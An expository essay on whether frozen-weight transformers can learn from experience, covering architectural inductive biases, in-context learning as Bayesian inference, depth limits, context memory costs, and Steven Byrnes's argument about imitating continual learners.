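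Monroe and colleagues argue that Ruoss and colleagues' earlier model handled the board badly because its position encoding weakened attention between opposite corners, even though they share a diagonal. This criticism may be mistaken, since Ruoss and colleagues report that their model learned its position encoding, which has no such weakening built in. But the gains from Monroe's model suggest that even a fairly small mismatch between an architecture and its problem can considerably reduce performance.

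### What a mismatch costs

In both images and chess, the general architecture lacked a built-in assumption that suits the problem, such as that neighbouring pixels are related or that a bishop moves diagonally. Such an assumption rules out many of the functions a network might otherwise learn, so the network needs fewer examples to find a good one. The networks without it could still learn the regularity from data, but they needed more examples.

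An architecture built for a different problem may need more computing than one designed for the task, and it matters a great deal whether that ratio stays fixed as systems grow. Suppose the avoidable error falls as C^(−a), where C is the computing power used in training. Halving the error then takes 2^(1/a) times as much computing. If two architectures have the same exponent a, the worse one needs a constant multiple of the better one's computing at every level of error. But if one has an exponent of 0.2 and the other 0.1 (numbers chosen for illustration), halving the error takes 32 times as much computing for the first and 1,024 times as much for the second. The gap then grows without limit as the error falls, so a mismatch that is only inconvenient at first eventually requires more computing than anyone can supply.

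The exponents do differ for neural force fields, which predict the forces on the atoms in a molecule. If you rotate the molecule, the forces rotate with it, and a designer can build this symmetry into the network. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) compared architectures with different degrees of built-in symmetry and found that more symmetry gave a higher exponent, so architectures without it fell further behind as the models grew. Changing the training objective instead, by adding a loss term that penalised violations of the symmetry, did not seem to bring the same benefit.

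*Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025) provides similar evidence. Transformers consistently performed worse than EquiformerV2, a network with such symmetries built in, at predicting the properties of materials, although training examples better suited to transformers might narrow the gap. Fitted exponents are also unreliable for predicting performance at much larger scales, as Mlodozeniec and Frei showed for language models. Even so, these results are evidence against the view that a practical amount of data can always make up for an architecture poorly suited to the problem.

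### When the architecture is the obstacle

The classic case of a firm limit is the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. In its simplest form it has a single layer of adjustable weights. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, it outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0 and outputs 0 otherwise. The function XOR ("one or the other but not both") should output 1 when exactly one input is 1. For a perceptron to compute it, the weights would have to satisfy four inequalities:

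- inputs 0, 0 give 0: b ≤ 0
- inputs 1, 0 give 1: w₁ + b > 0
- inputs 0, 1 give 1: w₂ + b > 0
- inputs 1, 1 give 0: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the second and third lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the first and fourth gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no such weights exist. More data can't help, because the four lines above already cover every possible example.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed such limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Adding a second layer is enough to solve XOR. One unit detects "at least one input is 1", another detects "both are 1", and an output unit fires when the first is active and the second is not. Keeping the single layer and adding the product x₁x₂ as a third input also works, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 0.5 is positive only when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1. The perceptron's limit was therefore absolute only for a single layer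 with the original inputs. Researchers knew that extra layers would help well before a method for training them came into wide use in the 1980s, so the obstacle in the meantime was training them.

A less absolute case comes from language modelling. Before the transformer, many language models were LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* compared the two on the same text, with up to 1,024 tokens of context. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did. Later in the passage, the LSTMs stopped gaining from more context, while the transformers kept improving.

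Other architectural choices hardly mattered in the same experiments. With the number of weights held fixed, a transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The LSTMs did worse because they couldn't look back at earlier tokens directly. A recurrent network's fixed-size memory must eventually lose information from a long enough text, but these LSTMs may have had room for 1,024 tokens and failed to learn what to keep. LSTMs were designed for sequences, so their trouble didn't come from being applied to a new kind of problem.

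### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, suppose a task has eight possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and a learner has seen six of the answers. There are four ways to fill in the other two. If all four are equally likely, every learner gets one of the two right on average, whatever it concluded from the first six.

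Any learner that generalises well must therefore be relying on some assumption that happens to fit its problem. But the theorem averages over all conceivable problems, nearly all of which are pure noise, and on that average Sutton's agents would do no better than a language model. It doesn't measure how much two real problems have in common, so it doesn't show that a method suited to predicting text won't suit learning from experience. If text, photographs and chess positions share some structure, perhaps because all three are complicated wholes made of reusable parts, one architecture can do well on all of them without contradicting the theorem.

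The theorem also allows the assumptions to come from outside the architecture, through the choice of training examples, the learning procedure, or pretraining on other data. Patel expects a language model to get them from pretraining.

### Where learning from experience might belong

Learning from experience may resemble image recognition, where the transformer lacked useful assumptions and needed more data to make up for it. That would be somewhat encouraging for people who want to build on language models, but experience is harder to collect than photographs. Dosovitskiy and colleagues could go from 1.3 million training photographs to 303 million because the photographs already existed. An agent that learns from its own actions has to wait for their results, and a robot can't practically attempt a physical task 300 million times. If the scaling exponents also differ between architectures,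 as they did for force fields, the transformer may need more experience than an agent can collect.

Or it may resemble the LSTM's trouble with long passages, if a system that has to keep learning for years needs a kind of memory that current models lack.

We can't tell which from these cases, mainly because the target behaviour was nearly always available as training data. The photographs came with labels, the Decision Transformer had recordings of agents that sometimes did well, and the chess model had 15.3 billion answers from Stockfish. They test whether a transformer can acquire a skill that someone or something already has. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a strong source of answers and is unlikely to do much better than that source.

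Leela Chess Zero is a partial exception. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes, Leela plays against itself, using its network to guide a search. The network then learns to predict which moves the search spent most time on and which side won. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) stresses that the network only imitates the search. But the search gets better as the network does, so the whole system improves through its own games. Recent versions of the network are transformers, so this is fairly good evidence that a transformer can be the learning part of a system that learns from experience.

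However, the search can look ahead only because the rules of chess are known. Sutton had the same reservation about mathematics. Leela also doesn't need to learn until after the game.

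## Can a network whose weights are frozen still learn?

The weights of a deployed language model never change, as Sutton objects, but how much this matters depends on what those weights compute. A program that keeps a running average has fixed code, but its output changes with the data. If a network's weights implement a similar program, the network can learn while it runs. Ordinary next-token training can produce such a program without anyone designing it.

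### A coin of unknown bias

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain this with coin tosses in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. Suppose a developer generates many sequences of tosses. For each sequence, she picks a new probability of heads, θ, uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and tosses a coin with that bias several times. She trains a network to predict each toss from the ones before it, using the usual next-token loss. The network never receives θ.

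Suppose the network has seen h heads in n tosses. The loss is lowest if its probability for heads equals the share of sequences with that beginning that continue with heads. For uniformly drawn biases, this share is

∫ θ · θ^h (1−θ)^(n−h) dθ / ∫ θ^h (1−θ)^(n−h) dθ = (h + 1)/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The left-hand side is an average over all possible biases, with more weight on those that make the observed tosses likely. The result is Laplace's rule of succession, which he notoriously applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recounts.

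| Tosses seen | Heads among them | Predicted chance of heads | Prediction after one more toss, if it lands tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The network's prediction is the same after one toss that lands heads as after seven heads in ten tosses, but a further tails changes it much less in the second case. So the network has to track how much evidence it has as well as its current estimate. Because its weights stay fixed, it has to do this in its working memory.

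Training rewards this behaviour. A network that always predicted 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69 per toss. The best possible predictor also starts at 0.69, but its average loss falls to 0.64 on the second toss and 0.54 on the eleventh. With more tosses it approaches 0.50, the average loss of a predictor that knew every coin's bias. Memorising particular coins doesn't help, because each sequence has a new one.

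Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM, with 20 memory cells, on 100,000 sequences of 10 coin tosses, then plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed a grid much like the one the theory predicts, with a place for each combination of the number of heads and the number of tails. The sequences "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" led to nearly the same place.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, repeated the exercise with two-layer transformers. They trained one on coins with uniformly drawn biases and another on coins whose bias was always either 0.2 or 0.8. The best prediction rule for the second set is different. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) calculates that after one head, the coin is 80% likely to be the 0.8 one, so the next prediction is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. No run of heads can take the prediction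 above 0.8. On these two kinds of coin, the second transformer lost 2.293 bits less than the first over 256 predictions, close to the 2.290 given by the exact calculation. Each network had learned an updating rule suited to the coins it was trained on.

### From coins to text

The same reasoning works for any collection of tasks. Let θ now stand for whichever process generates a sequence, and let P(θ) be how often that process appears in training. The predictor with the lowest expected loss is

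P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = Σ_θ P(θ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · P(xₜ | θ, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

This is Bayesian prediction. The prediction is an average over the tasks' predictions, each weighted by how probable that task is given the sequence so far. As evidence arrives, these weights (which are not the network's weights) shift towards the right task.

Not knowing the task in advance adds little to the total loss. The average includes the true task θ* with an initial weight of P(θ*), so the probability it gives to the whole sequence is at least P(θ*) times the probability given by a predictor that knew the task from the start. Its total loss is therefore at most −log P(θ*) higher. If the true task made up one in 1,000 of the training sequences, that limit is 6.9 nats, however long the sequence is. This helps to explain how a model can pick up a task from a handful of examples, even though training it by gradient descent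 took billions.

The theorem describes the minimum of the loss, which a real network may not reach. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states that reaching it requires a network expressive enough to represent the Bayesian predictor and training that fully converges. The first condition rules out what was earlier called an expressivity limit, and the second rules out a learnability limit.

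Xie, Liang and colleagues applied the idea to language in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). Documents are coherent over long stretches, so a model that infers which kind of document it is reading will predict the next words better. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" doesn't read like a normal biography, but each example fits the step from name to nationality, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

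Xie and colleagues modelled text as a mixture of hidden Markov models, which generate words while moving through a series of unobserved states. They proved that the model's prediction error falls to the lowest achievable level as the number of examples in a prompt grows, provided the examples add more information about the underlying concept than the unnatural joins between them remove. The proof also assumes that the model fits its pretraining distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept appeared in pretraining.

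They also trained models on a small artificial dataset built this way. Transformers and LSTMs both learned in context, and removing the shared concepts from the data showed that this learning depended on them. So the data seem to have mattered more here than the choice between two very different architectures. Larger models learned better in context even when their pretraining loss was no lower, which the theory doesn't explain. A scaling law for the loss can therefore miss improvements in this ability.

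### Recognising a task or learning it

Picking out a concept from pretraining is arguably recognition rather than learning. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that a transformer can do either, depending on its training data. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of K Markov chains, each with 10 states and with probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current one.

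When K was small, the network memorised the chains. It identified which chain a new sequence came from and used the stored probabilities, so it failed on chains outside the set. When K was large, it counted how often each state had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, so it could also predict chains outside the set. Counting in this way is close to the best possible method. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) shows that, for chains drawn at random in this way, the optimal predictor adds a constant to each count, which is the coin rule applied separately to each state.

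For some intermediate values of K, the network learned the general method first, then replaced it with memorisation as training continued. More training on the same data can therefore make a network worse at learning. The architecture was the same throughout, so the decline came from the data and the learning procedure.

Gibson and colleagues traced the counting method to particular parts of the network by cutting one connection at a time and measuring how the output changed. The first attention layer attaches a record of the previous state to each state. The second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and pools the states that came next. Researchers call this circuit an induction head.

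### Regression inside a transformer

Linear regression is a richer test than coins, because statisticians have several algorithms for it that give different answers. A hidden list of d numbers, w, determines an output y = w·x for each input x, and the learner must estimate w from examples. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on sequences of 40 examples, with a new w for each sequence, and asked which algorithm the transformers' predictions resembled. The main model had 16 layers, and the problems had d = 8.

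The transformer's predictions were very close to those of least squares, which picks the w with the smallest total squared error, and much further from those of one step of gradient descent or of averaging the most similar examples. With fewer than 8 examples, many values of w fit perfectly, and the transformer's predictions matched those of the smallest w that fit. This is sensible because each w in training was drawn from a distribution centred on zero.

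When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the outputs, the best method became ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy, with λ = σ²/τ²

Here X holds the inputs, y holds the outputs, I is the identity matrix, σ² is the variance of the noise, and τ² is the variance of the numbers in w. The penalty λ pulls the estimate towards zero, and should be larger when the data are noisier. At every noise level tested, the ridge predictor closest to the transformer used the Bayes-optimal λ.

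Size also affected which algorithm the networks resembled. One-layer models were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more resembled least squares. Akyürek and colleagues also trained separate small networks to read quantities from a transformer's activations on problems with d = 4. These small networks could recover Xᵀy, an intermediate step in the calculation, from around layer 7, and the estimate of w itself from around layer 12. This is suggestive, but a transformer doesn't necessarily use every quantity that can be read from its activations.

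von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, made a more specific claim about the mechanism. Start with an estimate W = 0 and take one step of gradient descent on N examples, with step size η. The new estimate is W = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ, so the prediction for a new input x is

ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Attention computes almost the same thing. It compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key, then adds up the earlier tokens' values, each weighted by its match. If the keys are the xᵢ, the query is x and the values are the yᵢ, the formula above is one attention layer without the softmax, the step that normally rescales the matches to add up to 1. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and η = 0.4. Gradient descent gives a slope of 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, so it predicts 6. In attention, the matches are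 3 and 6, and the weighted sum is 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6.

The construction shows that such weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a layer of this kind from scratch and found that its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step, with a step size that training had tuned. Averaging the trained weights with the hand-built ones left the loss unchanged. Several stacked layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps because they had also learned to correct for the curvature of the loss.

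These findings don't identify a single mechanism. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that full transformers use a faster method, which uses the loss function's curvature as well as its slope. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes inference as spread across many layers, with a much richer range of algorithms than gradient descent or copying. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their own result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. The disagreement doesn't matter much for whether frozen networks can learn, since all of these are learning algorithms.

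Feder and Urbanke extended the comparison to harder problems. In one, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of hidden items, such as a colour and a shape, that changed independently, and the code matching symbols to pairs differed in every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the two-layer transformers did no better than a method that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer models with more training had a loss about 0.040 bits per token higher than a predictor with full knowledge of the source, compared with 0.038 higher for the exact Bayesian predictor. Feder and Urbanke changed the model size, amount of training and training schedule together, so it is unclear which changes helped.

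### How far this carries to large language models

Their largest model had 26 million weights and trained only on artificial sequences. Akyürek and von Oswald likewise trained their models directly on regression problems. A language model trains on whatever people wrote, so we can't specify the family of tasks or compute the ideal predictor.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared how LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, learns from examples in a prompt with how it learns from examples through gradient descent. The two methods changed the model's outputs in different ways. Shen and colleagues concluded that it is an open hypothesis that the two are equivalent, and a 2026 survey, *Beyond the Black Box*, still describes the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question.

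Researchers have also given language models the coin problem. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models often start with skewed predictions about coins but then update them in roughly the right way. *BayesBench* (2026) compared models with the (h + 1)/(n + 2) rule over 100 tosses and found that predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5 and larger ones frequently became too confident.

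A stricter test is whether the network satisfies the martingale property, which holds when a predictor can't expect its prediction to move in a particular direction. Bayesian predictors satisfy it. After one head, for example, the coin rule gives heads a probability of 2/3. The next toss will raise this to 3/4 with probability 2/3, or lower it to 1/2 with probability 1/3, which averages to 2/3. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence that language models violate this property and so aren't strictly Bayesian, which is probably right. But a learner can improve with evidence without being ideal, and the coin experiments show that language models do.

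### From prediction to action

A coin's behaviour doesn't depend on the predictions, so this isn't yet learning from experience in Sutton's sense. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) also studied bandit problems in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. In these problems, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and must balance trying new ones against using the best so far. Agents trained across many such problems behaved much like the ideal Bayesian agent. A network with frozen weights can therefore learn from the results of its own actions, at least in small problems of a kind it has trained on.

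But prediction alone didn't produce those agents. Ortega and colleagues explain that a developer can generate coin tosses to train on, but usually has no recordings of optimal behaviour in a bandit problem. Training therefore has to improve the agent's choices through reward or copy them from an expert who knows the answer.

Borrowing from experts creates a subtle problem. If an expert who knows which option is best picks the left one, that is evidence that the left one is good. If the agent picks it, that is evidence of nothing, because the agent didn't know. A model trained only to continue recordings of experts could treat its own guess as an expert's choice and grow more confident for no reason. Ortega and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent choose the actions during training while the expert supplies only the targets. (Algorithm Distillation, a different approach, uses recordings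 of agents that are themselves still learning.)

### A fixed number of steps

As with the chess-playing transformer, the number of layers is the same for every input. The stored keys and values from earlier tokens don't add depth, because information only moves up through the layers. No path from the first token to the output has more steps than the network has layers. In von Oswald's construction, each layer performs one step of gradient descent, so a network with 100 layers would get 100 steps, however many examples it was given.

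Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a general version of this limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. Their theorem covers log-precision transformers, in which the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Any problem that such a transformer can solve in one pass belongs to a class called logspace-uniform TC⁰.

TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed depth and a size that grows only polynomially with the input. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. These problems can be solved in a fixed number of parallel steps, though longer inputs may need more processors. "Logspace-uniform" means that a program with very little memory can write out the circuit for any given input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any real network uses.

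Threshold gates can easily count heads, so a network of fixed depth can apply the coin rule. It probably can't follow a ball under one of five cups through a long series of swaps that may differ every time. The obvious method handles the swaps one after another, and most complexity theorists believe that no method with a fixed number of parallel steps exists, though nobody has proved it. A network with enough layers could still handle any particular number of swaps, so the limit applies only when the depth stays fixed as the series gets longer.

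This is an expressivity limit, so more data or a better objective wouldn't remove it. Merrill and Sabharwal trace it to the transformer's parallelism, which makes training at a massive scale practical, and they expect any other architecture that is as parallel to have similar restrictions.

A language model can use several passes to reach an answer by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, which is known as chain of thought. The output of the top layer then becomes input for the bottom one. In the cup problem, the model could write the ball's position after each swap, so that each new token requires only one easy step.

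In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal analysed what transformers can compute when they write intermediate tokens before answering. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), transformers that may write a polynomial number of these tokens can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no bound on the number of tokens, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that in the usual proofs, the model writes out the machine's state and memory and simulates the machine one step at a time.

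So a frozen transformer that can write as much as it needs could run any learning algorithm, and its fixed depth doesn't rule out learning. But the proofs show only that suitable weights exist, not that next-token training can find them. Each step the model writes also takes up room in its context.

### What fits in the context

Whatever a frozen model learns has to stay in its context, the text it can currently attend to. Reading n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons in each standard attention operation, so a text 1,000 times as long takes about a million times as many. The model also stores a key and a value for each token in every layer, so storage grows more slowly, in proportion to n. In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each key and each value, at two bytes per number, each token takes up about 2.6 megabytes. If an employee reads, hears and writes 40,000 tokens each working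 day, a year of work comes to 10 million tokens, which would need about 26 terabytes.

Developers can greatly shrink the stored keys and values, for example by having parts of the network share them. They can also have the model summarise old text or keep notes outside the context. A summary of coin flips can be perfect, because the numbers of heads and tails contain everything relevant. But in a job, people often find out only later which details mattered, so any summary risks discarding something useful.

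A long context also doesn't guarantee that the learning algorithm keeps working. Ortega and colleagues point out that a network's behaviour on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well it generalises, and the theory doesn't ensure that it generalises well. Their coin network trained on sequences of 10 tosses. The formula for the ideal prediction is the same after 1,000 tosses, but training included no sequences that long.

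### Hypotheses that training never supplied

The transformer trained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 has a different kind of limit, because it learned only to decide between those two biases. If the coin instead lands heads 95% of the time, the model's predicted probability of heads should level off at 0.8 and stay there, even after a million tosses.

Feder and Urbanke measured the same effect on a larger scale. They trained transformers on sequences of 64 symbols, in which each symbol again stood for a pair of independently changing items, but this time the code was fixed. Then they shuffled the code. The theory predicts that the loss will settle about 2.24 bits per token above that of a predictor that knew the source, however long the sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's excess was 2.31 bits per token, and the exact Bayesian predictor's was 2.30. Unlike the trained transformer,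 which should never catch up, a simple tally of which symbol follows which would eventually learn the shuffled source.

The problem also affects how a network responds to change. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 times in 100 tosses, and someone then swaps it for one that lands heads 10% of the time. After another 100 tosses with 10 heads, the first coin rule, (h + 1)/(n + 2), gives the next toss a 101/202, or 0.5, chance of heads, far above the true 0.1. The rule is optimal for coins that never change, and those were the only coins in training. In Feder and Urbanke's experiment, the process generating the sequences switched after 256 tokens. At token 1,024, the transformer was still losing 0.35 bits per token more than it would have without the switch, almost exactly as the theory predicted.

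A developer could fix this by including such changes in the training data so that the network learns to detect them, but then someone has to anticipate which kinds of change matter. Learning in context updates the network's estimate of which task it faces, but training fixes the set of candidate tasks and the rule for updating that estimate. This is probably the best reason for the claim by people at Oak Lab that the weights must be able to change.

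The limit is less restrictive when the training is broader. Ortega and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the training sequences come from running random computer programs. Every computable pattern then has some prior probability, and learning one that a 300-bit program can generate adds at most 300 bits of loss. An ideal predictor for these sequences could learn almost any pattern. No finite network can be that predictor, but a model trained on much of the internet, including proofs, programs, arguments and records of experiments, may be able to combine them into hypotheses that no single document contains. Feder and Urbanke expect language models to keep incurring extra loss on unfamiliar kinds of text, however long the prompt, but they haven't tested this.

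Sutton is therefore wrong if he means that a system with frozen weights can't learn at all. Theory and experiment both show that it can, and that training on next-token prediction is enough to produce this ability. But the theorems about Bayesian prediction cover only tasks from the training family, and the theorems about chain of thought assume unlimited room to write and weights that training may never find. Neither set of theorems shows that a frozen model could keep learning for years in a world that its training data didn't cover.

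## Can a model learn how to learn by imitating learners?

A network trained on coin tosses learned a rule for estimating a coin's bias, so a developer who wants a better learning rule might train a network on recordings of better learners. A transformer could read an agent's whole history from beginner to expert, predict each move, and perhaps pick up the agent's method of improving. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that learn the way brains do, argued in March 2026 that this won't work for any learner worth copying.

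### Copying a learner that changes its weights

Byrnes's main example is the deep Q network, a DeepMind program from 2013 that learned Atari games from the screen and the score. It estimates the long-run value of each action, mostly picks the one with the highest estimate, and keeps adjusting its weights so that the estimates fit what happens. Suppose we train a transformer to predict such a network's moves as the network improves at Breakout over a million steps, then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes thinks it may imitate the play it has seen quite well, but he doesn't expect it to keep improving for another 10 million moves, as the real network might, until it plays in ways it never saw in training.

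His reasoning is roughly this:

1. A real continual learner permanently changes its weights, and later changes build on earlier ones.
2. The imitator's weights are frozen, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads.
3. In practice, the only way to know what a large learning algorithm will have become after millions of steps is to run it for millions of steps.
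4. A system that does this is running the learning algorithm itself, so it isn't an imitator.

Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would succeed, because it could consider every possible program, including the one that runs the deep Q network. Training a transformer only finds the closest match among the functions a transformer can compute. He also accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few weight updates, as von Oswald and colleagues showed. A future model might therefore reproduce what a group of human experts would do in a minute, but not what they would do in a century.

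Step 4 seems to need more support. A transformer can run a learning algorithm that nobody wrote for it, as the coin predictors did with Laplace's rule. One critic told Byrnes that the imitator would have learned to run the learner's algorithm, and that nothing in principle makes this impractical. The argument therefore depends on how much computation it would take to run that algorithm inside a frozen network.

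Imitating the deep Q network exactly would take an impractical number of tokens. The 2013 version had roughly 680,000 weights. The 80-layer language model in the earlier memory estimate stores about 1.3 million numbers per token, so it has enough room. But each update depends on the one before, and the model can return results from its upper layers to its lower ones only by writing tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits, so writing out 680,000 weights at 16 bits each would take about 650,000 tokens. Doing this after each of a million updates would take 650 billion tokens.

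But the imitator only has to play as well as the learner, which doesn't require the same weights. There may be a faster way to learn to do that, since a person can become decent at Breakout in an afternoon. So Byrnes has a strong case against simulating a long learning process step by step, but a weaker one against the possibility that a model trained on learning histories could pick up a different, quicker way to learn.

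### What the argument leaves out

In the discussion that followed, Byrnes separated several claims that he had conflated. One is that imitation can't teach a frozen model to learn continually. A stronger claim is that no form of meta-learning can, including training by reward. The stronger claim follows from the same reasoning, because step 3 doesn't depend on how the frozen network got its weights.

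His third claim is that a model can use a set of related concepts fluently only if nearly all of them are already in its weights, having been used correctly many times in the training data. This needs separate evidence, because a model that can't simulate a million weight updates might still be able to understand an unfamiliar textbook.

The argument doesn't apply to systems whose weights keep changing. Byrnes would count a language model that repeatedly trained on its own best outputs as a real continual learner. He doubts that such a closed loop would produce useful new concepts, but treats that as a separate question. He also warns readers not to conclude that language models can't reach superintelligence. Even if his argument is correct, it implies only that the weights have to change, and a transformer's layers don't prevent that.

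Another participant in these debates largely agrees with him about in-context learning but says that relying on this view has made his own predictions worse. He now leans towards thinking that occasional fine-tuning, or training a model on its own reasoning, would be enough.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes illustrates the third claim with a thought experiment. A researcher trains a language model on text from before linear algebra existed, or on modern text with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed. The researcher then puts a pile of linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and asks hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail, however much it writes while thinking.

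His reason is that the concepts depend on each other. "A matrix is invertible if its determinant isn't zero" means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix, an inverse or a determinant is. Weeks of study change a student's brain, so a sentence that baffled her in September makes sense in November. A frozen model has to interpret the book afresh for each token it writes, in a single pass through its layers.

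A critic replied that the model could write down what it had worked out, for example that a matrix is a rule for turning one list of numbers into another. When the model read this back, its lower layers could quickly form a usable representation of "matrix", which the model could retrieve from the stored keys and values when processing later tokens. On this view, stored values do much the same job as updated weights.

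Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain explanations like that. He thinks the model's notes only make the textbook longer, and that no textbook of any length could convey eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had not been trained on linear algebra. He doesn't think it would help to add the private notes of Arthur Cayley, who developed matrix algebra in the nineteenth century. The critic conceded that current models are bad at this, but he thought training by reward might teach a model to write explanations that suit its own layers, and to try another when one didn't work.

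Both sides accept that a single pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps (the restriction behind the TC⁰ results). They disagree about how many steps it takes to understand something new. A layer can process every page of the book in parallel, so the number of concepts matters less than the length of the longest chain in which each concept requires the one before. The chain from vectors through linear maps, matrices, matrix multiplication and determinants to eigenvalues has about six links. A model with 80 layers could complete this chain if each link took 5 layers, but would get through only the first four links if each took 20.

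These numbers are made up, but they suggest that limited depth alone doesn't settle the case of linear algebra. The argument is stronger for a field in which hundreds of new ideas build on each other. Notes can also shorten a chain, because once the model has written down a procedure for computing a determinant, it can follow the procedure without rederiving it. Byrnes would say that following a procedure isn't understanding, and he may be right, but mathematicians also use many theorems without having the proofs in mind.

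He also cites indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and models tend to have more trouble with unusual private codebases than with familiar kinds of program. This is consistent with his view, but also with the milder view that models can learn new concepts from context, though slowly and unreliably.

### Models trained only on old text

Nobody seems to have run the linear algebra experiment, but researchers have built models that could be used for similar ones. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. These experiments need a separately trained model because telling a modern model to act as if it knew nothing after some date doesn't reliably remove the later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

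Talkie's training text is too recent for a test with linear algebra, since mathematicians already used matrices in the 1850s. But the text predates digital computers, so Levine and colleagues tested whether models like Talkie could learn the programming language Python from examples in the prompt. They trained pairs of models with the same architecture, one on old text and one on the modern web, and tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. Each model saw a few randomly chosen Python functions and had 100 attempts at each problem.

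The models trained on old text did far worse than their modern counterparts, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct answer was either a one-line program, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder by changing one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows some understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that mostly copies the prompt and occasionally changes a symbol would sometimes get this right by luck if it had 100 attempts.

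These results are about what Byrnes would expect, but they aren't a strong test of his claim. The models are small, and they had a handful of programs to learn from, not a textbook. The old text is also full of scanning errors. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised that to 70%. The modern models had also seen a great deal of code in training, so the comparison shows the value of that exposure more than a limit on what a model can learn from context.

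Another problem is that information from after the cutoff can leak into the training data. Talkie has learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, presumably because documents with wrong dates or modern introductions got past the filter. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to measure leakage using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. It measures how low a probability the model assigns to a description of each event, and whether the model can answer a question about it. A correct answer about something after the cutoff suggests a leak, but even a correct answer about an earlier event could come from a modern account of it. A few leaked pages might greatly affect the results of the linear algebra experiment.

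A larger model would make the test more informative, but old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Testing a more capable model would probably require modern text with the subject being tested removed. If that subject were linear algebra, removing everything that depends on it would take out most of quantum mechanics, statistics, computer graphics and machine learning.

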